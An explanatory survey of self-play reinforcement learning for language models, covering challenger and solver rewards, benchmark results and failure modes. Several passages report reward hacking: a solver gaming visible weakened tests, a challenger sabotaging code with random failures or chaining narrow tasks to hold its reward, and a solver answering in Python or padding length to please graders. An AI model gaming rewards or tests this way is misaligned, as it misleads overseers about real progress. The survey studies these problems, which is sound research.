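The question comes from the tests that the challenger weakened. In one published example, a test from the forecasting library Prophet fits a model, then fits a second model starting from the first one's parameters. The challenger's version leaves out the starting parameters, so the test no longer detects whether that feature is broken. The solver receives this change in reverse, as a patch that puts the parameters back. It also receives a fixed prompt, which explains that someone is improving the test suite with this patch and that the current code fails the new tests, and instructs it to fix the code.

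### Checking that the bug is real

The training program first runs the chosen tests on the original code, where a minimum number must pass. It then runs them on the broken code, where a minimum number of the tests that passed must fail. After the weakening patch is applied, some of the failing tests must pass again. Every listed test file must already exist in the original project, so the challenger cannot add its own.

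The bug must also change a minimum number of files, and each changed file must contribute to the test failures. To check this, the program restores one changed file at a time and reruns the tests. At least one failing test must pass each time, or the program rejects the bug. This stops the challenger from padding a small bug with irrelevant edits, but it also excludes some good bugs. If every failing test needs the same two broken files, restoring either one alone fixes no tests, so the bug is rejected.

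The published checks do not include a repeat run like Absolute Zero's. The challenger is prompted to leave out tests that pass only some of the time. If it includes one anyway, the checks could count a chance failure as an effect of the bug, and the solver could later lose its reward by chance.

### What the solver can and cannot see

The solver works on the broken project with the weakened tests in place and does not see the bug patch. The program also deletes the project's version history, which would otherwise reveal many answers, since some bugs undo a change recorded there.

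When the solver submits a repair, the program restores the listed test files to their original versions and runs the challenger's script, so the solver gains nothing by editing the tests. But the solver can see the weakened tests in full in the reversed patch, so it could write code that passes them without repairing the feature. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, and they suggest keeping some tests hidden in future versions.

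Self-play SWE-RL can turn a failed repair into a new question by giving the solver the code as the solver left it, with both the original bug and the failed fix. This produces the kind of mistakes people make when trying to write working code, which deleting code alone does not. It does this only once per bug, because further rounds would probably repeat existing bugs.

### The two rewards

The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass, including those that the bug never affected, and −1 otherwise. The challenger's reward depends on the pass rate p, typically over eight attempts:

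$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails a check} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For valid bugs, the challenger's reward is Absolute Zero's multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8. The challenger therefore still does best with bugs that the solver repairs about one time in four, which earn 0.37 on average, compared with 0.09 for bugs repaired half the time. An invalid bug earns only 0.2 less than a valid one that the solver never repairs, whereas in Absolute Zero the difference is 1.

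### Tests that existed before the bug

Unlike the challenger-written tests in Self-Questioning Language Models, these tests existed before the bug, and the original code passed them. A correct repair therefore always exists, since restoring that code would work. The challenger chooses which tests to use but does not set their expected results.

The tests check for the project's earlier behaviour, whether or not it was correct. If a test's expected result contains a mistake from the original code, the solver has to reproduce the mistake. A wrong repair can also pass if the tests cover too little.

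Absolute Zero's short programs also give reliable answers, but Wei and colleagues prefer real projects. They argue that someone who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python but not the knowledge stored in real codebases.

### Results and comparison with human issue reports

Wei and colleagues started with the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, Meta's open model for programming, before it had undergone any reinforcement learning. They trained it for 150 steps on 512 graphics processors, 448 of which only generated attempts. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people have checked, and by 7.8 points on the 731 public problems of the harder SWE-Bench Pro.

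Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, but the solver never saw such descriptions during self-play. As a baseline, Wei and colleagues trained the same model on the same Docker images with human-written issue reports, existing tests and the commands to run them. Self-play scored higher than the baseline on both benchmarks throughout training.

Self-play SWE-RL estimates the noise in a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about two points (one standard error). The gain over the starting model is far larger than that, but a lead of two or three points over the baseline would not be. The lead held on both benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The comparison covers only 150 training steps, so it doesn't show which method would do better with longer training.

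Two other groups have since run the method themselves as a rival to their own, and their gains were smaller.

| Run by | Model | Benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Code World Model, 32B | Verified | – | – | 10.4 |
| Wei and colleagues | Code World Model, 32B | Pro | – | – | 7.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Verified | 42.6 | 47.0 | 4.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Pro | 17.2 | 20.7 | 3.4 |
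| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Pro | 27.7 | 29.1 | 1.4 |

The last row comes from *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which started from only 101 software issues. The gain of 1.4 is about the size of the spread between the paper's evaluation runs. The experiments were also very small. The two runs whose costs the paper lists generated about 100 million tokens each, while Wei and colleagues trained on about 2.5 billion.

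*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao et al., 2026) ran three rounds with 12,000 bugs each. It also adapted R-Zero, which uses majority voting, to the same tasks. R-Zero finished at 41.8 on SWE-bench Verified, slightly below the starting model, while Absolute Zero reached 44.4. The results favour tests over votes for this kind of work, which is unsurprising because two correct repairs rarely have the same text, so they are hard to count as votes for one answer.

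### Which parts of the method matter

Wei and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn. A model trained only as a challenger got worse at repairing bugs. A model trained only as a solver, on valid bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, improved less than one trained with full self-play. They conclude that the solver needs a supply of bugs that changes as it learns.

The solver's improvement also depended on the kind of bug. When the prompt simply asked for bugs, the challenger made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver improved least. It improved more when the challenger deleted substantial pieces of code, and most with a mixture of deletions and reversals of past code changes.

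Accounting for difficulty in the challenger's reward helped surprisingly little. In one run, the challenger earned 1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, regardless of how often the solver repaired it. The full reward had only a "slight and largely negligible advantage" over this. Wei and colleagues suspect that the challenger can learn too little about what made a bug hard from one noisy number based on eight attempts. They add that bugs of the wrong difficulty waste computation but don't harm the solver.

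Liang and colleagues gave a solver 63 generated bugs and four attempts at each. It failed all four attempts on 47 bugs and passed all four on three, which left only 13 bugs with the mixed results GRPO needs to learn. If the solver's pass rate on every bug had been the challenger's ideal of about 26%, roughly 43 bugs would have had mixed results.

Training the challenger didn't fix this in their own framework, which rewards bugs that suit the solver's next stage of training. Ten of about 23 bugs from an untrained challenger had mixed results, compared with nine of about 25 from a trained one. The trained challenger's bugs were easier overall, and a stronger teacher model did better on them. The experiment had too few bugs to show whether a difficulty signal helps, but it gives no reason to doubt the finding by Wei and colleagues.

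### How a challenger could win without teaching anything

Wei and colleagues argue that the challenger, unlike a chess player, can win without continuing to improve, because it only has to hold the pass rate at its ideal value. They describe two ways of doing so that leave the solver with nothing useful to learn.

The challenger could introduce a bug that makes the program fail at random about three times in four, so that the solver succeeds a quarter of the time whatever it does. If the program had to give the same result on every run, the challenger could make success depend on the exact text of the solver's code, which differs between attempts. It could also scramble the whole codebase to stop the solver from finding the trick. Restoring the original test files prevents the challenger from hiding the trick in them, but the challenger also writes the script and the parser, and it can change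 the code itself.

In the other strategy, which needs no sabotage, the challenger picks one kind of problem and adjusts a single setting, such as the number of digits in a multiplication. It can also chain several tasks together and require the solver to get all of them right. If the solver succeeds at each task 80% of the time, a chain of six has a pass rate of 26%, which earns the challenger its highest expected reward, 0.37. When the solver reaches 90%, the challenger uses a chain of 13, and at 95% it uses 26 or 27. The solver becomes more reliable at one skill and eventually stops improving, while the challenger's reward stays just as high.

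The reward can even favour the narrow challenger, because a challenger that tries many kinds of bug cannot predict their difficulty as well. If half its bugs are impossible to fix and the solver repairs the other half 50% of the time, its average reward is −0.35. A challenger that has found a reliable way to adjust difficulty gets 0.37 every time.

The argument correctly describes what the reward permits, but it is weaker as a prediction of what training will produce. The difficulty reward had only a weak effect, and a challenger that has barely learned to use the solver's pass rate is far from controlling it precisely. Wei and colleagues also doubt that a model would find the sabotage strategy without some awareness of its own training situation.

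### Evidence that questions narrow

Questions do become less varied in mathematics. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a model to translate each of R-Zero's questions into a short program that solves it, then compared the programs instead of the wording. This counts a puzzle about chickens and rabbits as similar to one about cars and wheels. By this measure, R-Zero's questions became more alike during training, both within a round and between rounds, even though its own repetition penalty fell, which suggests growing variety.

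Li and colleagues' R-Diverse added a penalty for questions that resemble any earlier question. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average mathematics score kept rising for five rounds, to 52.6, compared with R-Zero's peak of 49.1. R-Diverse still decides answers by vote, so its improvement is further evidence that wrong labels are not the only cause of R-Zero's decline. But its solver also practised on stored questions from earlier rounds, when labels tend to be more accurate, so better labels may explain part of the gain.

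*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to Self-play SWE-RL. The challenger could edit a correct function in any way that made its tests fail, and it received the highest reward for bugs of medium difficulty. Tests can show that an edit broke something, but not that a programmer would make that edit. The solver's results on realistic bugs improved at first and then declined, especially on bugs that people had written or edited.

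The remedy uses 900 reference bugs from people and models. The challenger gets extra reward when its bugs resemble these, and the solver sometimes trains on them. The table shows the percentage of bugs repaired in 127 tasks.

| Source of the bug | Standard self-play | With reference bugs |
|---|---|---|
| People, editing correct code | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| People, editing a model's faulty code | 31.5 | 37.0 |
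| Mistakes by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| Mistakes by gpt-oss-20b | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 29.1 | 36.1 |

The untrained model averaged 25.8, so standard self-play still helped despite the later decline. The reference bugs mostly improved results on models' mistakes, rather than on the human bugs where the decline was worst. On bugs that people had put into correct code, the gain was fewer than two tasks. The reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test, which favours the method. But a solver that practised on those bugs with an untrained challenger averaged only 27.9, so the reference bugs work better when they also guide the challenger.

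This drift may be weaker in Self-play SWE-RL, whose challenger deletes existing code or restores old versions instead of making arbitrary edits. In an experiment on whole projects by Xiao and colleagues, the method's score rose in every round, but the gains shrank from 1.6 points in each of the first two rounds to 1.2, 0.8 and 0.2, ending at 48.0. They attribute the slowdown to a shortage of easy bug patterns in a fixed set of projects. Their own method, which aims bugs at the solver's recorded weaknesses, also levelled off, at 52.0.

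### Drift from human language

Wei and colleagues also argue that nothing in self-play keeps the players using the language they started with. Two players can exchange information in many codes, and a code specialised for the game can be more efficient than English. Similarly, human languages change beyond recognition over centuries, and a closed team of engineers can develop acronyms that nobody outside understands.

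Self-play can also mislead a model about how people behave. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The optimal reply is to accept any positive offer, but people often reject unfair ones, so a model that learned only from playing itself would misjudge how people respond. Wei and colleagues conclude that long self-play without human language is an unpromising way to train models to communicate well with people.

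Self-play SWE-RL gives little opportunity for such drift, because the challenger sends the solver no message. The solver sees a fixed prompt and a patch, and the tests check only the code it writes, so a private language would earn neither role any reward. Absolute Zero's induction questions, in which the challenger writes the solver a note, come closer to the situation in the argument.

The measured results show no sign of drift either. After 150 steps, the model was better at solving problems that people had described in ordinary language, though this tests how well it reads such descriptions, not how well it writes. When Wei and colleagues had the model write issue reports, the reports were incoherent, copied the test patches and fell into identical patterns. They attribute this to the model's limited language ability and to a reward that did not encourage quality. This shows that tests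 cannot teach good writing, but it does not show that self-play erodes it.

### Stopping before the challenger plays its best

Wei and colleagues still see some use for self-play. They recommend basing the challenger's work on large and varied real data, keeping the challenger close to its original instructions, and leaving language skills to training on human text. A challenger trained this lightly can still learn to produce valid bugs and roughly judge difficulty.

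Wei and colleagues' experiments support this advice for short runs. A challenger rewarded only for valid bugs did almost as well as one rewarded for difficulty, and the model still improved more than it did when trained on a fixed set of saved bugs. The experiments don't show how long a challenger can train before the narrow strategies appear. When Wei and colleagues tried to scale up the method, training became unstable and the model began to produce gibberish. They could not tell whether the settings or self-play itself caused this.

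## Language Self-Play: answers scored by a reward model

Language Self-Play, by Kuba and colleagues, scores every response with a reward model. It does so because a request such as explaining Montessori schooling has no single right answer, so a program can't check the response as it could check a code repair by running the project's tests. One language model plays both challenger and solver, and the method uses no collection of prompts, documents or answers.

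### How the reward model learns its scores

Kuba and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2 for the runs they report. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe how they trained this family of open reward models. Each training example is a prompt x with two responses, one of which a person or a language model preferred. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the difference between the scores sets the probability that response a beats response b:

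$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead means 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

The reward model's training set contained 26 million pairs. People checked a small part of it under a strict protocol, and language models labelled most of the rest, partly using the human-checked pairs as examples. Kuba and colleagues call their method data-free, but it depends on a great deal of human judgement, which reaches the solver through the reward model. Self-play replaces the prompts, which are easier to collect than human judgements.

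On a benchmark of human preferences, where guessing would score 50, the 3-billion-parameter reward model scored 69.1 and GPT-4o scored 67.7. A small reward model can therefore match a much larger general model at predicting these preferences, but both often disagree with people.

### The minimax game

The two roles pull the same number in opposite directions. The solver tries to maximise the expected reward R, and the challenger tries to minimise it by its choice of instruction q:

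$$\min_{\text{challenger}} \; \max_{\text{solver}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(q, a)\right]$$

The challenger's reward is therefore −V, where V is the average reward of the solver's answers. If the solver's answers average 0.8 on one instruction and 0.4 on another, the challenger learns to write more instructions like the second.

The cheapest way to win this game is to write gibberish, because no answer to gibberish can score well. The penalty for drifting from the starting model, a KL divergence weighted by β, discourages this. Against a fixed solver, the best challenger then writes instruction q with a probability proportional to

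$$\pi_0(q) \; e^{-V(q)/\beta}$$

where π₀(q) is the probability that the starting model would write it. An instruction that the starting model would almost never write stays rare unless its low score outweighs that.

How well the penalty works depends on β. Suppose the rewards run from 0 to 1 and the starting model writes nonsense once in a million attempts. With β at 0.1, the best challenger writes nonsense at most about 2% of the time, even if answers to nonsense always score 0 and answers to everything else score 1. With β at 0.01, it could write almost only nonsense. The penalty also does little against instructions that are fluent but impossible to carry out, because the starting model readily writes them.

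### The second version: a quality score for both roles

Kuba and colleagues call the game described so far LSP-Zero. The full version, LSP, adds a quality score from the original model, on a seven-point scale, to the rewards of both roles.

In LSP, the solver's average reward for an instruction is V + Q and the challenger's is −V + Q, where Q is the average quality score. These add up to 2Q, so both roles gain from a sensible exchange. In LSP-Zero the two rewards add up to zero, so whatever one role gains the other loses. The table shows three invented cases, with V and Q rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

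| Instruction | V | Q | Challenger's reward in LSP-Zero | Challenger's reward in LSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensible and easy | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Sensible and hard | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

Nonsense earns the challenger the most in LSP-Zero and the least in LSP, where a sensible but hard instruction comes first.

The quality score is only as good as the judgement of the original model, which has 3 billion parameters. Song and colleagues found that models of about this size gained nothing from judging their own answers to mathematics problems. However, the score is mainly needed to recognise nonsense, which is easier than marking mathematics.

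### Drift towards the impossible

Kuba and colleagues publish two series of instructions from different points in training. In the first, after 500 iterations, the challenger asked how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to project-based learning. After 1,000 iterations, it asked for the 100-metre submarine with one scuba tank, and also required the submarine to surface by itself after 20 minutes. After 1,500, it asked for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters.

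The second series went the same way. After 1,000 iterations, the challenger asked for instructions that a five-year-old could follow to build a bridge from ten wooden blocks and a piece of string. By 1,500, it was asking for 2,048 lines of assembly code to subtract one number from another, which takes only a few lines.

The later instructions are harder mostly because they add more conditions. This lowers the solver's score, but it is doubtful that the solver can learn much from them. Its answer on the submarine began with a reasonable warning that the task was highly challenging, if not impossible. It then gave the water pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times the surface pressure, when it is about 11 times. The plan for the bridge uses twelve blocks and ends by suggesting that the child walk across it. The assembly program sets both numbers to zero before subtracting them.

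The reward model scores only the text of an answer and cannot launch the submarine or run the program. All of these answers have tidy headings, numbered steps or commented code. Someone with a calculator and a box of blocks would quickly find the mistakes, but the loop includes no such check.

Using −V as the challenger's reward also has a more technical weakness. The reward model's training formula contains only score differences between two responses to the same prompt, so it would give the same probabilities if every response to submarine questions scored five points lower. This doesn't matter to the solver, whose answers compete only with other answers to the same instruction. But the challenger's reward compares scores across instructions, and preference training doesn't directly determine how those scores should compare. The challenger could therefore get higher rewards by asking about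 any subject the reward model scores low, whether or not the solver is bad at it.

An earlier game of the same kind, in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), avoids this. It also scored open-ended answers with a reward model, but it rated each prompt by the gap between the best answer's score and the average score (or the worst, in one variant). A constant added to every score for a subject therefore cancels out. If four answers to the submarine question all score 0.2, the gap is zero and the prompt counts as useless, whereas Language Self-Play would rate it highly. If they score 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the prompt counts as useful because the solver can evidently do much better than it usually does.

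Ye and colleagues used this signal to pick prompts from an existing, mostly human-written collection, and had a model write variations on them. They didn't train a challenger on the signal. Their method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding user requests, from 52.6% to 62.4%. Because it starts from human prompts, it is a weaker test of self-play, but its difficulty signal looks sounder than −V.

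### Results on AlpacaEval

Kuba and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-following model from Meta, and tested it on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's answer. As a baseline, they trained the same model with GRPO on existing data. They then ran self-play twice, starting once from the original model and once from the baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the original, overall and on the Vicuna questions, a conversational subset of AlpacaEval.

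| Training | Started from | All questions | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on existing data | Untrained model | 40.9 | 28.7 |
| LSP-Zero | Untrained model | 40.1 | – |
| LSP | Untrained model | 40.6 | – |
| LSP-Zero | Data-trained model | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| LSP | Data-trained model | 43.1 | 46.3 |

Because GPT-4o can declare a tie, a model with a 40% win rate has not necessarily lost more often than it won. Kuba and colleagues assume that the untrained model would win, tie and lose equally often against itself, which gives a baseline win rate of 33.3%. Relative to that baseline, training on existing data gained 7.6 points, and self-play without existing data gained 6.8 or 7.3.

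The size of these gains depends heavily on the assumption. If two equal models tied a tenth of the time, each would win 45%, and all five trained models would be worse than the untrained one. A 40.9% win rate is an improvement only if more than about 18% of comparisons end in ties. The data-trained model's 28.7% on Vicuna is below even the win rate assumed for equal models, so either training on data made the model worse at conversation or ties are more common on those questions. Counting losses as well as wins would settle the question.

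Self-play can be compared with existing data without the reference line. Starting from the untrained model, the three methods score within 0.8 points of each other, roughly six questions out of 805, so self-play did about as well as training on real prompts. Both kinds of training used reward-model scores, which may be why the source of the prompts mattered little.

When training continued from the data-trained model, LSP raised the win rate by 2.2 points and LSP-Zero lowered it by 0.9, which Kuba and colleagues take as further support for the quality score. The 2.2-point gain, about 18 questions, is not much larger than the sampling error of a single win rate (1.7 points). The Vicuna figures correspond to 23, 29 and 37 wins out of 80 questions, so LSP won 14 more Vicuna questions than the data-trained model did, and only about four more on the other 725.

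That is a real gain in one kind of task, and it fits the conversational, open-ended instructions that the challenger practises writing. LSP did worse than the model it started from on Koala, a subset of questions that people typed into chatbots. Kuba and colleagues think this is probably because the challenger tends to write structured, orderly instructions, while those from real users are less tidy. They aim to make the questions more varied in future work.

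### Reward hacking: answers in Python

For much of the development work, Kuba and colleagues used a different, older reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. With that model, the solver learned to answer most queries in Python, even when code was of no use, evidently because the reward model scored code highly.

With every method tested, the reward kept rising during these runs but the AlpacaEval scores did not. Training on existing data had the same problem, so the fault was in the reward model and not in the self-play. A challenger trained to elicit low scores can correct this only if the reward model gives Python answers low scores on some instructions. If the reward model scores code highly on every instruction, the challenger cannot find any that expose the fault.

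Kuba and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-V2 was much more reliable, but it is hard to know in advance how reliable a reward model will be. Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2, compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench, the standard test, were not consistently better on seven newer tests than those scoring about 80. Kuba and colleagues noticed the problem with their reward model through AlpacaEval, an outside evaluation not used in training, whereas the reward alone would have suggested steady progress.

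### The reward model as a ceiling

Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that, without verifiable rewards, the reward model's judgement limits how good the trained model can become. Once the solver's answers differ only in ways the reward model can't rank, the scores no longer help identify better answers. They say human knowledge of the physical world is another limit, and they hope embodied AI systems will one day overcome it by collecting their own evidence.

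A later experiment shows a ceiling of roughly this kind. *J-Zero* includes a run on Qwen3-4B-Base with a larger Skywork reward model that stayed fixed. This run kept up for three iterations with one in which the reward model was also trained, then levelled off. Its average score on three open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 before training to 16.4, while the run with the updated reward model reached 20.8. Training with the fixed reward model therefore achieved about 60% of the gain.

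Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train without a reward model in *G-Zero*, arguing that model judges cap improvement and that a solver can exploit the judges' preference for length or formatting. The challenger writes a question together with a hint. The program then measures how much less probable each word of the solver's unaided answer becomes once the solver has read the hint. A large drop earns the challenger a high reward, since it suggests that the question was hard and the hint told the solver something new. The solver then trains to prefer its hinted answer over its unaided one.

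A hint can change an answer without improving it, and G-Zero doesn't check whether the answer improved. When *J-Zero* tested G-Zero on the same 4B model, the open-ended average rose only from 9.6 to 10.9, well short of what the fixed reward model achieved. This favours a limited reward model over none, but language models also grade these benchmarks and may share some of the reward model's preferences.

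## SCOPE and J-Zero: answers graded by a judge model

The fixed reward model in Language Self-Play limits how far the solver can improve, and two later frameworks change how answers are scored. In SCOPE, released by Kwan and colleagues in May 2026, a judge model writes a checklist for each task and grades the answers against it. J-Zero, from August 2026, keeps a reward model but continues to train it during self-play.

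### Three roles from one model

SCOPE starts with three copies of one instruction-tuned model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of them, the challenger and the solver, train with GRPO. The third is the judge, whose weights never change.

The challenger receives a Wikipedia article and a task type: long-form question, summary, plan or essay. It makes one to three searches, then must write a task that requires a fact from each search. The solver sees only the task and answers it using the same search engine. The judge sees the task and the documents it was based on. It writes a rubric of three to five criteria, then grades each answer 1 or 0 on each criterion.

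Kwan and colleagues' claim that SCOPE is the first data-free self-play framework for open-ended tasks is too broad. A month earlier, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, had one model write tasks, answers, rubrics and grades from passages of text. Their framework, POP, generates all its tasks once and trains the model only on the answers. SCOPE adds a challenger that trains against the solver.

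### One task from document to score

One published example starts from an article on the *El Faro*, an American cargo ship that sank in a hurricane in 2015, killing all 33 crew. In the first iteration, the challenger asked which hurricane was nearby and how many people died. By the third, it had searched further, found the official investigation's conclusions, and asked for a balanced assessment of whether the loss was an unavoidable storm casualty or a preventable systems failure.

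The paper does not print the rubric for this task. A rubric in SCOPE's format, based on the passage that the challenger found, could look like this:

1. Identifies the captain's decision to sail into the hurricane's path as the probable cause.
2. Explains the weaknesses in the shipping company's safety management.
3. Identifies the open scuttles (small hatches) as a contributing factor.
4. Identifies the lack of an enclosed lifeboat as a contributing factor.
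5. Evaluates both explanations before reaching a conclusion.

An answer that meets the first, second and fifth criteria scores 3/5, or 0.6. Before the solver trains on a task, its previous version answers the task four times. If these attempts meet three, two, three and one of the five criteria, the average score is 0.45. The program keeps the task because it accepts averages from 0.2 to 0.8. (In the challenger's training, an average of 0.45 would earn a difficulty reward of 0.9 out of 1.) The earlier question about the hurricane's name would probably average more than 0.8 and be discarded.

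### Two gates and a length penalty

Before writing a rubric, the judge makes two yes-or-no checks on each task. In the first, it considers only the task and decides whether a researcher could find the people, places and works named there. This should stop questions like "Temptations singer", which passed the check in Search Self-play. In the second, the judge decides whether the task relates to the source document. A task that fails either check earns the challenger no difficulty reward.

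Without these gates, the challenger drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the article. If it wrote "Explain why safety at sea matters" for every article about a shipwreck, the solver would meet the general criteria but miss the specific ones, so its average score would be near one half. The challenger would then get the full reward while the solver kept practising the same essay. Qwen3-8B averaged 37.7 on eight open-ended benchmarks before training. After three iterations, it averaged 43.1 with the gates and 37.4 without them. Kwan and colleagues removed both gates together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributes.

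The solver's own form of reward hacking is length. A longer answer is more likely to contain whatever the rubric requires, and model judges tend to favour long answers anyway. SCOPE therefore multiplies the rubric score by a factor that depends on the answer's length n in tokens:

$$L(n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \le 1024 \\ 0.05 + 0.475\left(1 + \cos\left(\pi\,\frac{n - 1024}{1024}\right)\right) & \text{if } 1024 < n < 2048 \\ 0.05 & \text{if } n \ge 2048 \end{cases}$$

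The length penalty multiplies the reward for a 1,536-token answer by 0.525, so an answer of that length that meets all five criteria earns less than a 1,000-token answer that meets three. Without the penalty, Qwen3-8B cut back its reasoning to make room for longer answers, and its average fell to 32.8. Both weakened versions kept pace with the full method for two iterations and fell behind only in the third, so a shorter experiment would have missed both problems.

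### What the rubric has to hide

Kwan and colleagues state that learning continues only if the rubric contains something from the document that is not in the task. The *El Faro* task mentions neither the scuttles nor the lifeboat, so the solver has to find them. If the rubric required only a balanced assessment, the solver could score well by rephrasing the question. As the solver gets better at finding the hidden facts, the challenger has to write tasks that hide new ones.

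In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model learns from its own data only if the data contain structure that is new to it but within its reach. It learns nothing, they argue, from data that look random to it.

Hidden content alone is therefore not enough. One published SCOPE rubric, for a summary of a plan to build a sports arena, requires the answer to mention that the promoter bought a basketball franchise for $125,000 in 2003. A good summary could leave this out, and the solver can't predict which details the judge will pick. Criteria like this reward answers for listing as many facts as possible, which the length penalty has to discourage. Kwan and colleagues do not measure how many of their criteria are like this.

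### Results on three models

As a baseline, Kwan and colleagues trained the same models with the same judge on about 9,000 curated prompts whose rubrics came from stronger models. The table gives averages over the eight open-ended benchmarks and over seven short-answer benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmarks | Before | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-ended | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
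| Qwen2.5-7B | Short answers | 45.9 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Open-ended | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Short answers | 54.0 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Open-ended | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Short answers | 40.0 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

On open-ended tasks, SCOPE is ahead by 1.4 and 1.6 points on two models and behind by 0.5 on the third. Without repeated runs, this is best read as a tie. That is still a good result, because SCOPE used the challenger's tasks and rubrics from an 8-billion-parameter judge, while the collection it was compared with depended on much stronger models.

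Some of the gain comes from learning to use the search tool. Qwen2.5-7B gained 10.4 points, 6.5 of them in the first iteration, and Kwan and colleagues note that the solver had not previously learned the format for searching over several rounds. SCOPE has no control that rewards format alone. A longer run on Qwen3-8B reached 44.8 after six iterations, with the gain per iteration shrinking to 0.4.

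The short-answer gains are a little surprising because SCOPE trains on no short-answer questions, but most of these benchmarks draw on Wikipedia, which the solver had practised searching. To measure the effects of searching and answer writing separately, Kwan and colleagues combined the first-iteration solver with parts of the third-iteration one. On HotpotQA, whose questions link several facts, better searches alone added 3.6 points and better answer writing alone added 0.9. On NQ, which has single-fact questions, better searches added 0.6 points and better answer writing added 2.7.

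The curated prompts did worst on creative writing, where they lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 24.9 to 21.0, while SCOPE raised it to 28.4. SCOPE's gain seems to depend on practice in writing, because when Kwan and colleagues left essays out of the challenger's task types, the score was 20.3, below the untrained model's. They suggest instead that training on documents builds a general skill in combining information.

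### Writing the rubric is the harder job

The judge both writes rubrics and grades answers, and Kwan and colleagues tested the two jobs separately. They varied the size of the model doing one job from 4 to 32 billion parameters while an 8-billion-parameter model did the other, then trained the solver for one iteration. Changing the grader's size moved the open-ended average by only 0.7 points, from 41.5 to 42.2. A 4-billion-parameter rubric writer lowered the average by 2.8 points, more than the whole gain of that iteration, while a 32-billion-parameter rubric writer raised it by only 0.5.

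The rubrics for the arena task show why. The smallest model wrote that the answer should identify key events and motivations, which almost any answer on the topic does. The 8-billion-parameter model required the answer to mention the $150 million project, the 2001 proposal and the franchise purchase. A specific rubric is also easier for the grader to apply, because it can check for details such as a dollar amount.

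*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result by training the rubric writer, which earned a reward when its rubric led a small, frozen judge (1.7 billion parameters) to score the better of two answers higher. A solver trained on these rubrics averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, against 66.7% with rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 59.7% with a Skywork reward model. EvoLM has no challenger and trains on about 271,000 existing prompts.

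Grading may matter more than SCOPE's experiment suggests, because the solver trained for only 20 steps with each grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for several hundred steps with a weak or a strong grader, and had three leading models check the grades. On medical tasks, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

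In a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. SCOPE avoids this error, the most common one, because its instructions limit each criterion to a single requirement.

Even a strong grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. With the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. SCOPE's judge is instructed to write only positive criteria, so an answer on the *El Faro* with all five required points and three invented ones would score 1. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training, which SCOPE could apply after writing its rubrics and before training the solver.

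### How J-Zero picks tasks

J-Zero uses no documents, rubrics or searches. Its challenger and solver are two copies of a Qwen3 base model. Its judge is an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model from the same family that Language Self-Play used. The "zero data" in J-Zero's name therefore doesn't count the preference labels used to train the judge.

The challenger's reward is 1 minus the judge's average score for the solver's answers, minus R-Zero's repetition penalty. This is nearly the same as the −V reward in Language Self-Play, so it also favours impossible tasks. J-Zero compensates when it selects the solver's training tasks. The challenger writes a large pool of tasks, the solver answers each one several times, and the program keeps the tasks whose scores have the largest standard deviation.

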